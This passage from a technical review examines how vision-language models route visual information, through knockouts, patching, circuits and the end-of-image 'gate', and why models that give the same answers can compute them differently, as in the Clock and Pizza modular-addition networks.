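Some of the information may have gone through special tokens, which mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Salazar and colleagues neither blocked nor patched these tokens. They mention this gap to explain why blocking the last token's access to the question had little effect, at most 1.6 points in tasks that use the text-mediated path. The same gap applies when they block the direct path, since the special tokens after the image can also attend to the image. The test with the noise image is better evidence for the fallback, because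 the researchers supplied the visual information only through the text tokens.

Patching also has limits, because it combines text states from one picture with image states from another, which never happens in normal use. When the two conflict, the percentages show only which one determines the answer, so they could miss a path that usually contributes a little. For open recognition questions, a large hidden contribution from the text is unlikely, because patching the text states didn't shift the probabilities either.

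### When the correct answer is only the best of four

In the test with noise, accuracy on synthetic localisation was 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. The two measures can differ this much because accuracy depends only on which of "top", "bottom", "left" and "right" has the highest probability, while the restoration score uses the correct word's probability among all the words in the vocabulary.

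Suppose a shape is on the left, and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.90 for the clean picture and 0 for the noise image. After patching, "center", which is not one of the four valid words, has a probability of 0.95, "left" has 0.03, and the other three valid words have less. The restoration score is 0.03 divided by 0.90, or about 0.03, but the answer still counts as correct because "left" has the highest probability of the four valid words.

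In the experiment, "center" was the most likely word after patching in 399 of the 400 runs. The correct word was always the most likely of the four candidates, but in 105 runs it wasn't among the five most likely words overall.

"Center" was already the most likely word in 184 of 400 runs on the clean pictures, before any intervention. "Left" and "right" came first in 108 runs each, and "top" and "bottom" in none. The model probably ranked "center" first for shapes above or below the middle. The 100% accuracy on clean pictures also depends on excluding that word.

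The text tokens thus held enough information for the model to rank four given words, but not enough for it to produce the right one when the prompt didn't list the options. With the options listed, the restoration score rose to 0.80, so whether the text-mediated path is sufficient for this task depends on whether the model has to choose from a list or find the word itself.

### Where spatial information is stored

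Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined spatial questions more closely in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They also swapped hidden states between photographs and their mirror images. Swapping image tokens in early layers changed the model's answers, as did swapping text tokens after the middle layers. Swapping only the words for the objects, such as "dog" and "cat", had this effect in a narrow band of middle layers, so these words seem to hold the objects' positions for a short stretch of the computation.

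The researchers then tried to isolate the part of a word's hidden state that encodes position. They placed objects at each position of a four-by-four grid and recorded the hidden state of the object's word, $\phi(i,j)$, for each grid position $(i,j)$. Subtracting the average over all positions, $\bar\phi$, removes most of what the word means:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \phi(i,j) - \bar\phi$$

Averaging these differences over many objects gives a vector for each position, which they call a spatial ID. To test it, they took the model's representation of the word for an object in a new photograph, added the vector for one side, and subtracted the vector for the mirrored position. If the position encoded in the word determines the answer, the model should then treat an object on the left as if it were on the right.

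Across 11 models, steering with spatial IDs reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5% of cases. Much of the raw effect may therefore come from disturbing the network. The strength of the disturbance is unclear because the paper's formula makes the added vector five times as long as the hidden state, but according to the accompanying text, the hidden state's length stays roughly the same.

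The experiment still goes further than showing that text tokens matter, because the researchers predicted which way each vector would move the answer. Shifting an object's position also changed answers about whether it was close to or far from another object, in the expected direction. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that spatial IDs may be only one part of a more complex system.

According to Salazar and colleagues, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for direct reading. In its experiments with controlled images, the last token could retrieve an object's attributes from the image tokens. A typical task was to name the colour of the square to the left of a green square.

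Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. Kang and colleagues asked for a relation between two objects, whereas Cui and colleagues asked for a colour, which Salazar and colleagues classify as recognition. That classification is debatable, since the model also has to work out which square is on the left. It may find the square with help from the question's tokens and then read the colour directly from the image. Asking for both the colour and the relation in the same pictures would separate the effect of the task from that of the images.

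### One task, two circuits

We can know the path without knowing which parts of the network carry out the computation along it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in *Same Task, Different Circuits* by giving a model the same problem as a picture and as text, such as counting the bananas in an image or in a list of words. They used five tasks and three models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

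For each version of a task, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that can do most of the task. They estimated each component's importance from the effect of swapping in its output from a different prompt. They then kept the most important components and replaced the outputs of all the others. If the correct answer outscores a wrong one by 10 in the full model and by 0 when every component's output is replaced, a circuit with a gap of 8.5 has a faithfulness of 85%. They chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

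On average, the circuits for the picture and text versions shared only 18% of their combined components. If we ignore the correction for chance, this is like two circuits of 100 components each with about 30 in common. The overlap was close to zero at the tokens that held the picture or the list, 12% at the question's tokens and 38% at the last token.

Different components could nevertheless perform the same function. When the researchers swapped the two versions' circuit components at the question's tokens, faithfulness stayed high, and the same was true at the last token. When they swapped the components that processed the picture and the list, faithfulness fell to the level of randomly chosen components. The two versions therefore differed mainly in how the model processed the data before it reached the question's tokens.

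This may also limit how well the text-mediated path works. The hidden states of image tokens become more similar to those of the matching words as they pass through the layers, but much of this change happens after the question's tokens have attended to the image tokens. To correct the timing, Nikankin and colleagues copied image-token states from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on the picture versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions.

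The researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, so some of the gain may come from the search. As a control, they also copied later states into earlier layers for the text versions. The gain there was smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

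## Models that answer the same questions through different tokens

A model can switch between the direct and the text-mediated path when the task or prompt changes, so a fair comparison of two models should use the same pictures and wording. Ideally, both models also give the same answers, because a model may process a question differently when it can't solve it. Few comparisons meet these conditions. The closest is in an appendix by Salazar and colleagues, who ran their knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

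### The same 400 shapes

With the open prompt, all three models ranked the right shape first among four candidates for all 400 synthetic recognition pictures, so they match on every answer, not only on average accuracy.

The table gives each model's accuracy with and without an image. The last three columns show the change in percentage points when the researchers blocked one connection.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Without an image | Last token can't read the image | Question tokens can't read the image | Last token can't read the question |
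|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Qwen3-VL | 100.0% | 24.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, InternVL3.5 | 100.0% | 26.5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, LLaVA-1.5 | 100.0% | 24.5% | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |
| Localisation, Qwen3-VL | 100.0% | 24.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, InternVL3.5 | 100.0% | 23.0% | −1.5 | 0.0 | −9.0 |
| Localisation, LLaVA-1.5 | 75.8% | 27.5% | −5.5 | −49.5 | −47.2 |
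| Relations, Qwen3-VL | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, InternVL3.5 | 100.0% | 28.2% | 0.0 | −37.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-VL still named every shape when the question tokens couldn't read the image. LLaVA's accuracy fell to 24.5%, exactly its score without an image, even though its last token could still read all 576 image tokens.

The two models therefore depend on different connections to give the same 400 answers. This doesn't yet show that they normally use different paths, because Qwen3-VL may have a fallback path that LLaVA lacks.

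### A conflict between two tests of LLaVA

Patching and knockouts point to different routes for shape recognition in LLaVA. Salazar and colleagues report from patching that LLaVA follows the same overall pattern as Qwen3-VL except on localisation, which suggests that both models recognise shapes through the direct path. In the knockouts, however, LLaVA loses only 0.5 points without the direct path, but fails when the question tokens cannot access the image.

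LLaVA's question tokens may hold the shape's position, which the last token uses to find the shape in the image. The two pictures in each recognition pair show different shapes of the same colour in the same place, so patching would replace the position with an identical one and leave the answer unchanged, whereas a knockout would remove the position altogether. This would explain why blocking the direct path did so little harm only if the question tokens also held the shape itself as a fallback, as they do in Qwen3-VL.

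Information about the shape might also move into LLaVA's question tokens gradually, across several layers. The layer-by-layer test could miss this because it replaces the tokens' hidden states at only one layer, and the tokens can still attend to the original picture in later layers. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers ruled out this problem by also replacing the states at all layers at once, but they report no such test for LLaVA.

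A third possibility is that the knockout disrupts LLaVA in a way that has little to do with its normal path. Question tokens that can't read the image may push the model towards a default answer, which outweighs the shape information that the last token reads directly.

The last column of the table suggests a gap in both tests. If LLaVA's question tokens passed the shape straight to the last token, blocking that step should have been about as harmful as stopping them from reading the image. It lowered the score by 16.5 points, while stopping them from reading the image lowered it by 75.5. The special tokens, which neither test covered, may have relayed the shape. They could also have helped Qwen3-VL keep its perfect score under all three blocks.

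Patching LLaVA's question tokens at all layers would test whether information about the shape moves gradually. Using image pairs that differ in position as well as shape would test whether the question tokens supply a location, and patching the special tokens separately would show what they relay. The output probabilities could be used to test the idea of a default answer. If the last token still receives information about the shape, "star" should be slightly more probable for pictures of stars than for pictures of other shapes, even when another word is the most probable.

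### Localisation and relations

For localisation with simple shapes, patching and knockouts give consistent results. In the patching experiments, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 used the direct path and LLaVA used the text-mediated one. When knockouts blocked the flow of information from the image to the question tokens, LLaVA's accuracy fell to about its no-image level, while the other two models lost no accuracy.

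However, the three models aren't equally accurate on this task. LLaVA located only 75.8% of the shapes correctly, and the patching experiment tested each model only on the pairs it solved. The task may be harder for LLaVA, and that difficulty could itself favour the text-mediated path, as natural images do for Qwen3-VL. The comparison could easily be repeated on pictures that all three models answer correctly, though this wouldn't make the pictures equally difficult for them.

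Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also match on all 400 relation questions. Both use the text-mediated path, but blocking its first step lowered InternVL3.5's score by 37 points and Qwen3-VL's by only 10.5. Two models can therefore share a path and still differ in how well they perform without it. LLaVA can't serve as a comparison because it scored 28.5% on these questions, barely above its 24.8% without an image.

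### A single token as a gate

In some models, most of the visual information passes through one token that belongs to neither the image nor the question. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Chameleon (7 and 34 billion parameters) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 with LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. All of these models have a special end-of-image token directly after the picture. It can attend to every image token, and every text token that follows can attend to it.

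The researchers first showed the models 10,000 pictures of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". They measured how the text tokens divided their attention across the image part of the sequence. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40 to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15 to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, its share was above 30 to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received 10 to 20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% afterwards.

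A large share of attention doesn't mean that a token carries much information. In Chameleon-7B's middle and final layers, the largest share, 66 to 86%, went to the last image token. The researchers therefore also measured what each token contains, using neighbourhood overlap. For each picture $i$, they find the $k$ pictures whose hidden states at the same token are most similar, $N_k(i)$, and count how many belong to $G(i)$, the pictures of the same kind of animal:

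$$\chi = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k(i)\cap G(i)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures and $k$ is 30. A value of 0.4 means that, on average, 12 of the 30 nearest pictures show the same animal. With 100 kinds of animal and 100 pictures of each, fewer than one would match by chance.

The overlap at the end-of-image token rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, but it stayed near zero at Chameleon's last image token. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, the overlap stayed above 0.4 at the ordinary image tokens, but in later layers it dropped below 0.1 at the end-of-image token.

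### What happens when the gate closes

Serra and colleagues then blocked attention from the text tokens to either the end-of-image token or all the image tokens. VQAv2 consists of questions about photographs, and MS-COCO scores measure how closely a caption resembles human-written ones. Each cell gives the VQAv2 score, then the MS-COCO score.

| Model | Normal | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
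|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.37 / 0.01 |
| Janus-1.3B | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| VILA-U-7B | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.02 |

Chameleon-7B did worse when it lost the end-of-image token than when it lost all the image tokens. Losing that one token cut its caption score by more than 90% and Chameleon-34B's from 0.47 to 0.01. The last four models in the table did about as well without it. In Janus, the token's hidden states contained a lot of information about the kind of animal, but the model evidently didn't need it.

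Emu3 is a weaker case. On VQAv2, blocking the image tokens lowered its score more than blocking the end-of-image token did. The researchers describe Emu3's losses from blocking the end-of-image token as roughly 50% across tasks. That fits its captioning results, but its VQAv2 score fell by only 16%.

Chameleon-7B also has a second, smaller route for image information, through the last image token. Blocking only that token lowered the caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, which is most of the loss from blocking all the image tokens. Serra and colleagues write that no special token except the end-of-image token plays a significant role, but this result contradicts that claim for captions.

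The zeros in the table probably overstate how much the image tokens contribute. A model that has lost only the image information should still guess some yes-or-no questions correctly, as Pixtral and VILA-U may have done with scores of 0.37 and 0.39. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00, so the block may have stopped them from producing usable answers.

A patching experiment gives better evidence that Chameleon and Emu3 normally use the gate. The researchers paired 20 kinds of animal, such as bald eagles with barn spiders. While a model processed a picture of one animal, they replaced the end-of-image token's hidden state at one layer with the state from a picture of the other. The second animal then became more probable than the first in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, the same replacement had no measurable effect. The test covers only naming animals,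 so it doesn't show that the gate carries everything a model needs to answer more detailed questions.

Chameleon-7B and Janus both score 0.51 on VQAv2 but respond to the two blocks in opposite ways. The equal scores are a coincidence, since the study wasn't designed to match the models on accuracy. They also don't show that the models answer the same questions correctly. If two models each answer 51% of the same questions correctly, both may be right on as few as 2% of all the questions. The researchers also drew 2,000 questions at random for each model, so the questions may differ.

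### Training history and image format

Developers trained Chameleon and Emu3 from scratch on images and text together, but built the other four models from language models that already worked on text.

Serra and colleagues suggest that this history helps create the gate. A model that starts from a language model can learn to represent pictures in a form its existing layers can handle. In LLaVA-OneVision, image and text states become more alike in later layers, where their median cosine similarity reaches about 0.5 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). In Chameleon, the similarity stays below 0.10 in every layer. If image and text states remain this different, a token that collects the picture's content and passes it to the text could be useful.

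They propose two further causes. Chameleon and Emu3 learned to generate images as well as text, which may encourage a model to keep the two separate. Both models also receive pictures as codes for local visual features, whereas encoders such as CLIP produce vectors that already reflect what the picture shows.

The comparison can't separate all three causes. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no gate, so image generation alone doesn't seem to be enough. But training from scratch and low-level image codes occur together in Chameleon and Emu3 and in none of the others. Separating them would require a model trained from scratch with a CLIP-like encoder, or an adapted language model that receives low-level codes. The models also differ in size and training data, and the researchers had to fine-tune Emu3 themselves because its developers had released separate versions for generating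 and understanding images.

Another experiment by Serra and colleagues avoids most of these differences by training the same model in two ways. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples, either normally or with the end-of-image token hidden from the text. The normally fine-tuned models still did much worse when the researchers blocked this token, but the scores of those trained with it hidden approached their normal scores under the same block. Accuracy with all tokens visible stayed roughly constant during training.

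So the architecture doesn't make the gate necessary. A short period of retraining can teach the same network to pass visual information through other tokens, with little change in accuracy. But the test shows only that the retrained models can work without the gate. They might still use it when it is available, and repeating the animal swap on them would show whether they do.

### Where three architectures combine image and text

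One might expect cross-attention to make a larger difference than training history, because it changes how the image enters the language model. Saporita and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which uses cross-attention, with LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which place image tokens in the text sequence. They tested the models on captioning photographs and answering questions about charts (ChartQA) and text in photographs (TextVQA).

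They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured how much less probable a model's answer became. Long answers need a correction, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $p$ is this product in a normal run, $\hat p$ is the product with attention blocked, and $L$ is the number of tokens, the change in percent is

$$\Delta = 100\cdot\frac{\hat p^{\,1/L}-p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}}$$

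If a block lowers each token's probability by 5%, the uncorrected probability of a 125-token answer, the average length in ChartQA, would fall by 99.8%, while the corrected measure would fall by 5%.

The three models combined image and text at different depths. In LLaVA, the text tokens took in visual information in two stages, starting in the earliest layers. Llama did this in a single stage, starting at the first cross-attention layers. Qwen2.5-VL also had a single stage, but only in the middle layers, and in the final layers its last token relied more on information taken directly from the image.

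Llama's text tokens can't receive visual information before its first cross-attention layer. Cross-attention doesn't explain the difference between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which both put image tokens in the input sequence. Their encoders, language models and training data all differ, and the study doesn't show which of these matters.

Llama and Qwen2.5-VL also answered the map question, and Xiu and colleagues grouped them together because both had high synergy on it. Saporita and colleagues didn't test that question, but their results suggest that two models in the same group can combine image and text in different layers.

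Which tokens carry the visual information can also change as a model writes. On ChartQA, the models reasoned step by step before answering. When the researchers supplied the complete reasoning and asked only for the final answer, blocking the text tokens' access to the chart had much less effect. It had almost none in Llama and Qwen2.5-VL, presumably because the reasoning already contained the relevant values. LLaVA still depended somewhat on the chart.

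The study also measured which words depend most on the image, but these results are harder to interpret. Among frequent words in the ChartQA answers, "examine" lost 77% of its probability in Llama and 62% in Qwen2.5-VL, and "first" lost 66% in LLaVA. The researchers call such words visually grounded, but "examine" and "first" don't name anything in a chart. Without the chart, a model may begin a different kind of reply, which would make these words less likely even if they don't depend on any specific visual detail.

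The models differ in both accuracy and individual answers. The main analysis uses the questions that each model answered correctly. On ChartQA, that was about 400 questions for LLaVA and 2,000 for each of the others. The researchers repeated the TextVQA analysis with wrong answers and found the same patterns, so the differences there probably don't come from selecting correct answers. The different sets of questions could still affect the comparison on ChartQA.

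### One model, two input layouts

Even a single model's route depends on how the input is arranged. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) traced information through models that process images, video and sound, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. When a video with its soundtrack came before a question with four options, information moved from the video and sound to the question tokens in the middle layers, then from the question tokens to the last token in the late layers.

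The other layout had several separate items, typically four sound clips, then the text of the question, a picture, and finally the options. The model had to choose the clip that matched the picture. Information from the clips and the question moved into the picture's tokens, and from there to the last token. Information from the clips also passed separately through the option letters. Blocking the last token's access to the letters of the wrong options made the correct answer more probable, so the options apparently compete.

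The researchers suggest that token order produces this difference, because tokens near the end of the prompt are best placed to collect information. In the first layout these tokens belong to the question, and in the second they belong to the image and the options. Two identical models could therefore appear to use different routes if one received the image before the question and the other after it.

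Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe the first layout as having one sequential path and the second as having two parallel paths, but the number of paths depends partly on how they group the tokens. When they split the question in the first layout into its text and its option letters, they found two routes there too. Some information went straight to the letter of the correct option, and some went through the question text first. Both routes met at that letter, whereas in the second layout the last token received information from two separate places.

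This study compares layouts instead of models, and the two layouts come from different benchmarks with different questions. It, too, matches on neither accuracy nor individual answers. The tests on several separate items cover only the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni.

The researchers traced only correct answers, but this does not reliably exclude guesses when accuracy is low. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 42% on the main video benchmark, where chance is 25%. If it solved some of the questions and picked evenly among the four options on the rest, nearly half of its correct answers would be guesses. The average effects would then combine questions that the model solved from the video and sound with questions that it guessed.

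## Why the same answers do not reveal the same mechanism

Salazar and colleagues blocked connections inside Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which let them tell the models apart on 400 pictures that both named correctly. Most comparisons of models record only answers. Agreement on a test set doesn't guarantee that two models compute the same function, meaning that they would give the same output for every possible input. Even if they do, they may compute it in different ways. Many comparisons don't even establish that the models agree on the test set.

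### How closely two models match

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9), both are wrong on 1%, and only one is right on the other 18%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure whether two systems fail on the same questions more often than chance predicts. If models $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and err independently, the expected share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong is

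$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means the two systems fail on exactly the same questions. In the example, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If the models were both right on 87% of the questions and both wrong on 7%, $c_{\text{obs}}$ would be 0.94 and $\kappa$ would be 0.67, with no change in either model's accuracy.

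Geirhos and colleagues used this measure, error consistency, to compare people with sixteen image classifiers. On ordinary photographs, both were about 96% accurate. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the error consistency between people and classifiers was close to zero. The classifiers were much more consistent with one another. The researchers conclude that people and these networks probably use very different strategies. They consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. However, similar errors are not always necessary, because two copies of one program would fail on different questions if random noise caused their errors.

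Error consistency can't compare two models that answer everything correctly, because $c_{\text{exp}}$ is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. It also ignores which wrong answer a model gives, so two models that choose different wrong options on a question count as agreeing. The table ranks possible matches between models from weakest to strongest.

| What matches | What may still differ |
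|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which questions each model gets right |
| Right and wrong on the same questions | Which wrong answers they give |
| The same answer to every question | The probability of each answer |
| The same probabilities for every question | The response to other inputs |
| The same probabilities for altered inputs as well | The computation behind them |

A shared wrong answer is usually better evidence of similarity than a shared right one. Two good models may both answer "Massachusetts" to a question about a map simply because it is correct. If both gave the same unusual wrong answer, the agreement would need another explanation, such as similar training data or a similar way of reading maps.

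### From a test set to a function

A test set contains only a small fraction of the inputs a model can receive. If two models agree on 400 questions drawn at random, they could still disagree on up to about 0.75% of questions of the same kind, at 95% confidence. The sample puts no limit on how often they disagree on other kinds of questions. Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 agreed on all 400 shapes, but only Qwen3-VL could reliably tell how two objects were related, so the two models don't compute the same function.

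Even complete agreement between two models' answers would not show that they use the same mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list. Quicksort splits the list around a chosen element and sorts each side, while Mergesort sorts two halves and then merges them. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), a book on theories of the mind, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do it by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

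### The clock and the pizza

Unlike the sorting programs, which people wrote, the networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learned their task from data. They received two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and had to output the remainder when the sum is divided by 59. There are only 3,481 possible pairs, so experimenters can test a network on all of them.

The networks learn to place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, the number $t$ sits at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi/59$. The networks also use circles on which neighbouring numbers lie further apart. An earlier study found that some networks add the two numbers' angles, much as we add three hours to 10 o'clock to get 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. In their analysis, other networks take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions,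 which lies inside the circle, and work out the answer from its direction. They call this the Pizza algorithm because each possible answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula doesn't contain $c$, so it shrinks every candidate's score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. The factor is 0.99 for 10 and 12, which are close together on the circle. It is 0.03 for 10 and 39, which are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The correct answer then leads by so little that a small error in the computation can change the result.

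Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer on another. A Pizza network and a Clock network both scored 100% with all their circles. With only three circles, the Clock network still scored 100%, but the Pizza network dropped to 91.4%, and with one circle it dropped to 32.8%.

Two measurements distinguished these networks. The first compares how the output scores respond to small changes in the vector for $a$ and in the vector for $b$. The similarity between these responses was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network. The second, distance irrelevance, is low if the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The Pizza network's attention always gave both numbers the same weight,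 while the Clock network could learn the weights.

The networks therefore gave the same answer to every possible question and still appeared to use different algorithms. Their output probabilities differed, though, because the Pizza network's scores depended on the distance between the numbers. Comparing those probabilities could have distinguished the networks without access to their hidden states. The sorting programs can't be distinguished this way because their outputs are identical in every respect.

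### Is it really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed the contrast in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both kinds of network follow one more general procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer fits all the groups well.

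McCracken and colleagues treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, much as programmers can implement one search procedure with different data structures. Whether the networks are strongly equivalent depends on which operations count as basic. If multiplying two inputs and taking an absolute value are basic, the algorithms differ, because Clock needs the multiplication and Pizza needs only the absolute value. If narrowing the answer down to a set of nearby numbers is basic, the algorithms are the same.

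*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from much the same team, examines a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. It studies groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation within such a group, and the 3,481 input pairs formed a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

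Their evidence for similar hidden states is strong, but their claim that the two kinds of network are very close on every measure is not well supported. When they repeated the comparison of responses to $a$ and $b$ on many trained networks, the statistical distance between the two kinds was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference in their own table. They also report in an appendix that some neurons in networks with learnable attention respond partly to the sum $a+b$, as expected from a partial Clock. The difference may therefore be one of degree, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that hybrids exist.

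The same paper gives another example of networks that reach the same answers with different internals. In a network that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together, the input pairs formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions to describe. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see both as steps in computing the same map from two circles to one. The difference still matters for predicting the effect of interventions, because an intervention designed for the torus, such as changing the position of $a$ while leaving $b$ untouched, has no exact counterpart on the disc, where only the sum of the two positions remains.

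### When the image and the text disagree

Researchers cannot test a vision-language model on every input, but they can choose inputs on which different mechanisms should give different answers. If a picture of a car has the caption "an image of a car", a model that uses only the picture and one that uses only the caption both answer "car". If the caption mentions a horse instead, the first model still answers "car", while the second answers "horse".

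In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, all with about 7 billion parameters. They took pictures from five datasets, added captions that named the wrong object or colour, and asked the models either what was in the image or what the caption said. The prompt listed five options, including the answer that matched the image and the one that matched the caption.

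The models failed in different ways. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, often giving the image's answer instead. LLaVA-1.5 made the opposite mistake on two of the datasets. Qwen2.5-VL usually followed the instruction, but its accuracy varied by dataset. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, it reported the image correctly in 91.7% of cases and the caption in 86.0%. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, the figures were 34.5% for the image and 98.3% for the caption. When the caption matched the image, accuracy was generally higher than with one input alone, and these differences were much less visible.

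Hua and colleagues also found attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that influence whether the model answers from the image or the caption. Multiplying the output of one head by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 47.5%, but lowered accuracy on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. The head evidently pushes the model towards the image even when the question is about the caption. Because a factor of ten is far outside normal operation, the experiment shows that the head can have this effect, but not how much it contributes in an ordinary run.

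Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that blocked attention in LLaVA, looked for where a model makes this choice. In *Instruction Anchor*, they gave models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, and an instruction to follow either the picture or the passage. They then blocked attention in windows of three layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Preventing the answer tokens from attending directly to the picture or passage made little difference, but preventing the instruction's tokens from attending to the picture or passage clearly weakened the preference for the requested source.

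The words that named the source mattered, but blocking the words that set the answer's format, such as "with a single word", had little effect. When the model went on to follow the instruction, the logit lens showed the instruction's tokens favouring the requested answer in only about half of cases in the early layers, but in over 95% in deep layers. Zhang and colleagues also report that blocking 5% of the attention heads they had identified severely damaged the models' ability to follow the requested source but preserved their general abilities. Amplifying such heads corrected up to about 60% of failures.

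These heads would be hard to find with ordinary questions. When the picture and the text support the same answer, choosing the wrong source doesn't change the answer, so a model with a working selection mechanism can give the same answers as a model without one.

The problem is even clearer with sound and video, because the picture in an ordinary clip often reveals the sound. For *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) collected 500 clips and replaced the soundtrack in half of them with one from another clip. They asked models, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, to describe what they saw and heard, and used another language model to score the descriptions. The scores agreed well with human ratings (rank correlation of 0.82 for sound). Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% for sound on the original clips and 23% on the altered ones.

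On the original clips, blocking the answer's access to the audio tokens didn't lower the score for sound. The model could apparently infer a bark from the sight of a dog. On the altered clips, blocking access to the video in deep layers improved the description of the sound. A score of 60% on ordinary clips therefore shows little about whether a model uses the soundtrack.

### Predictions for fusion and arbitration

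The same approach could distinguish fusion from arbitration, the two strategies that Xiu and colleagues inferred from the map question. The prediction below comes from two simple models of these strategies, and none of the studies above has tested it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the picture supports one of them with strength $v$. A caption supports an answer with strength $t$, and it may be true or false. The clarity of the picture, $\lambda$, runs from 1 for a clean image to 0 for one with no usable content. A fusing model adds up the evidence:

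$$P(\text{picture's answer}) = \sigma(\lambda v \pm t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign is plus for a true caption and minus for a false one. An arbitrating model uses only the picture, $\sigma(\lambda v)$, while the clarity is above some threshold, and only the caption, $\sigma(\pm t)$, below it. With $v = 4$, $t = 2$ and a threshold of 0.5, the picture's answer has these probabilities:

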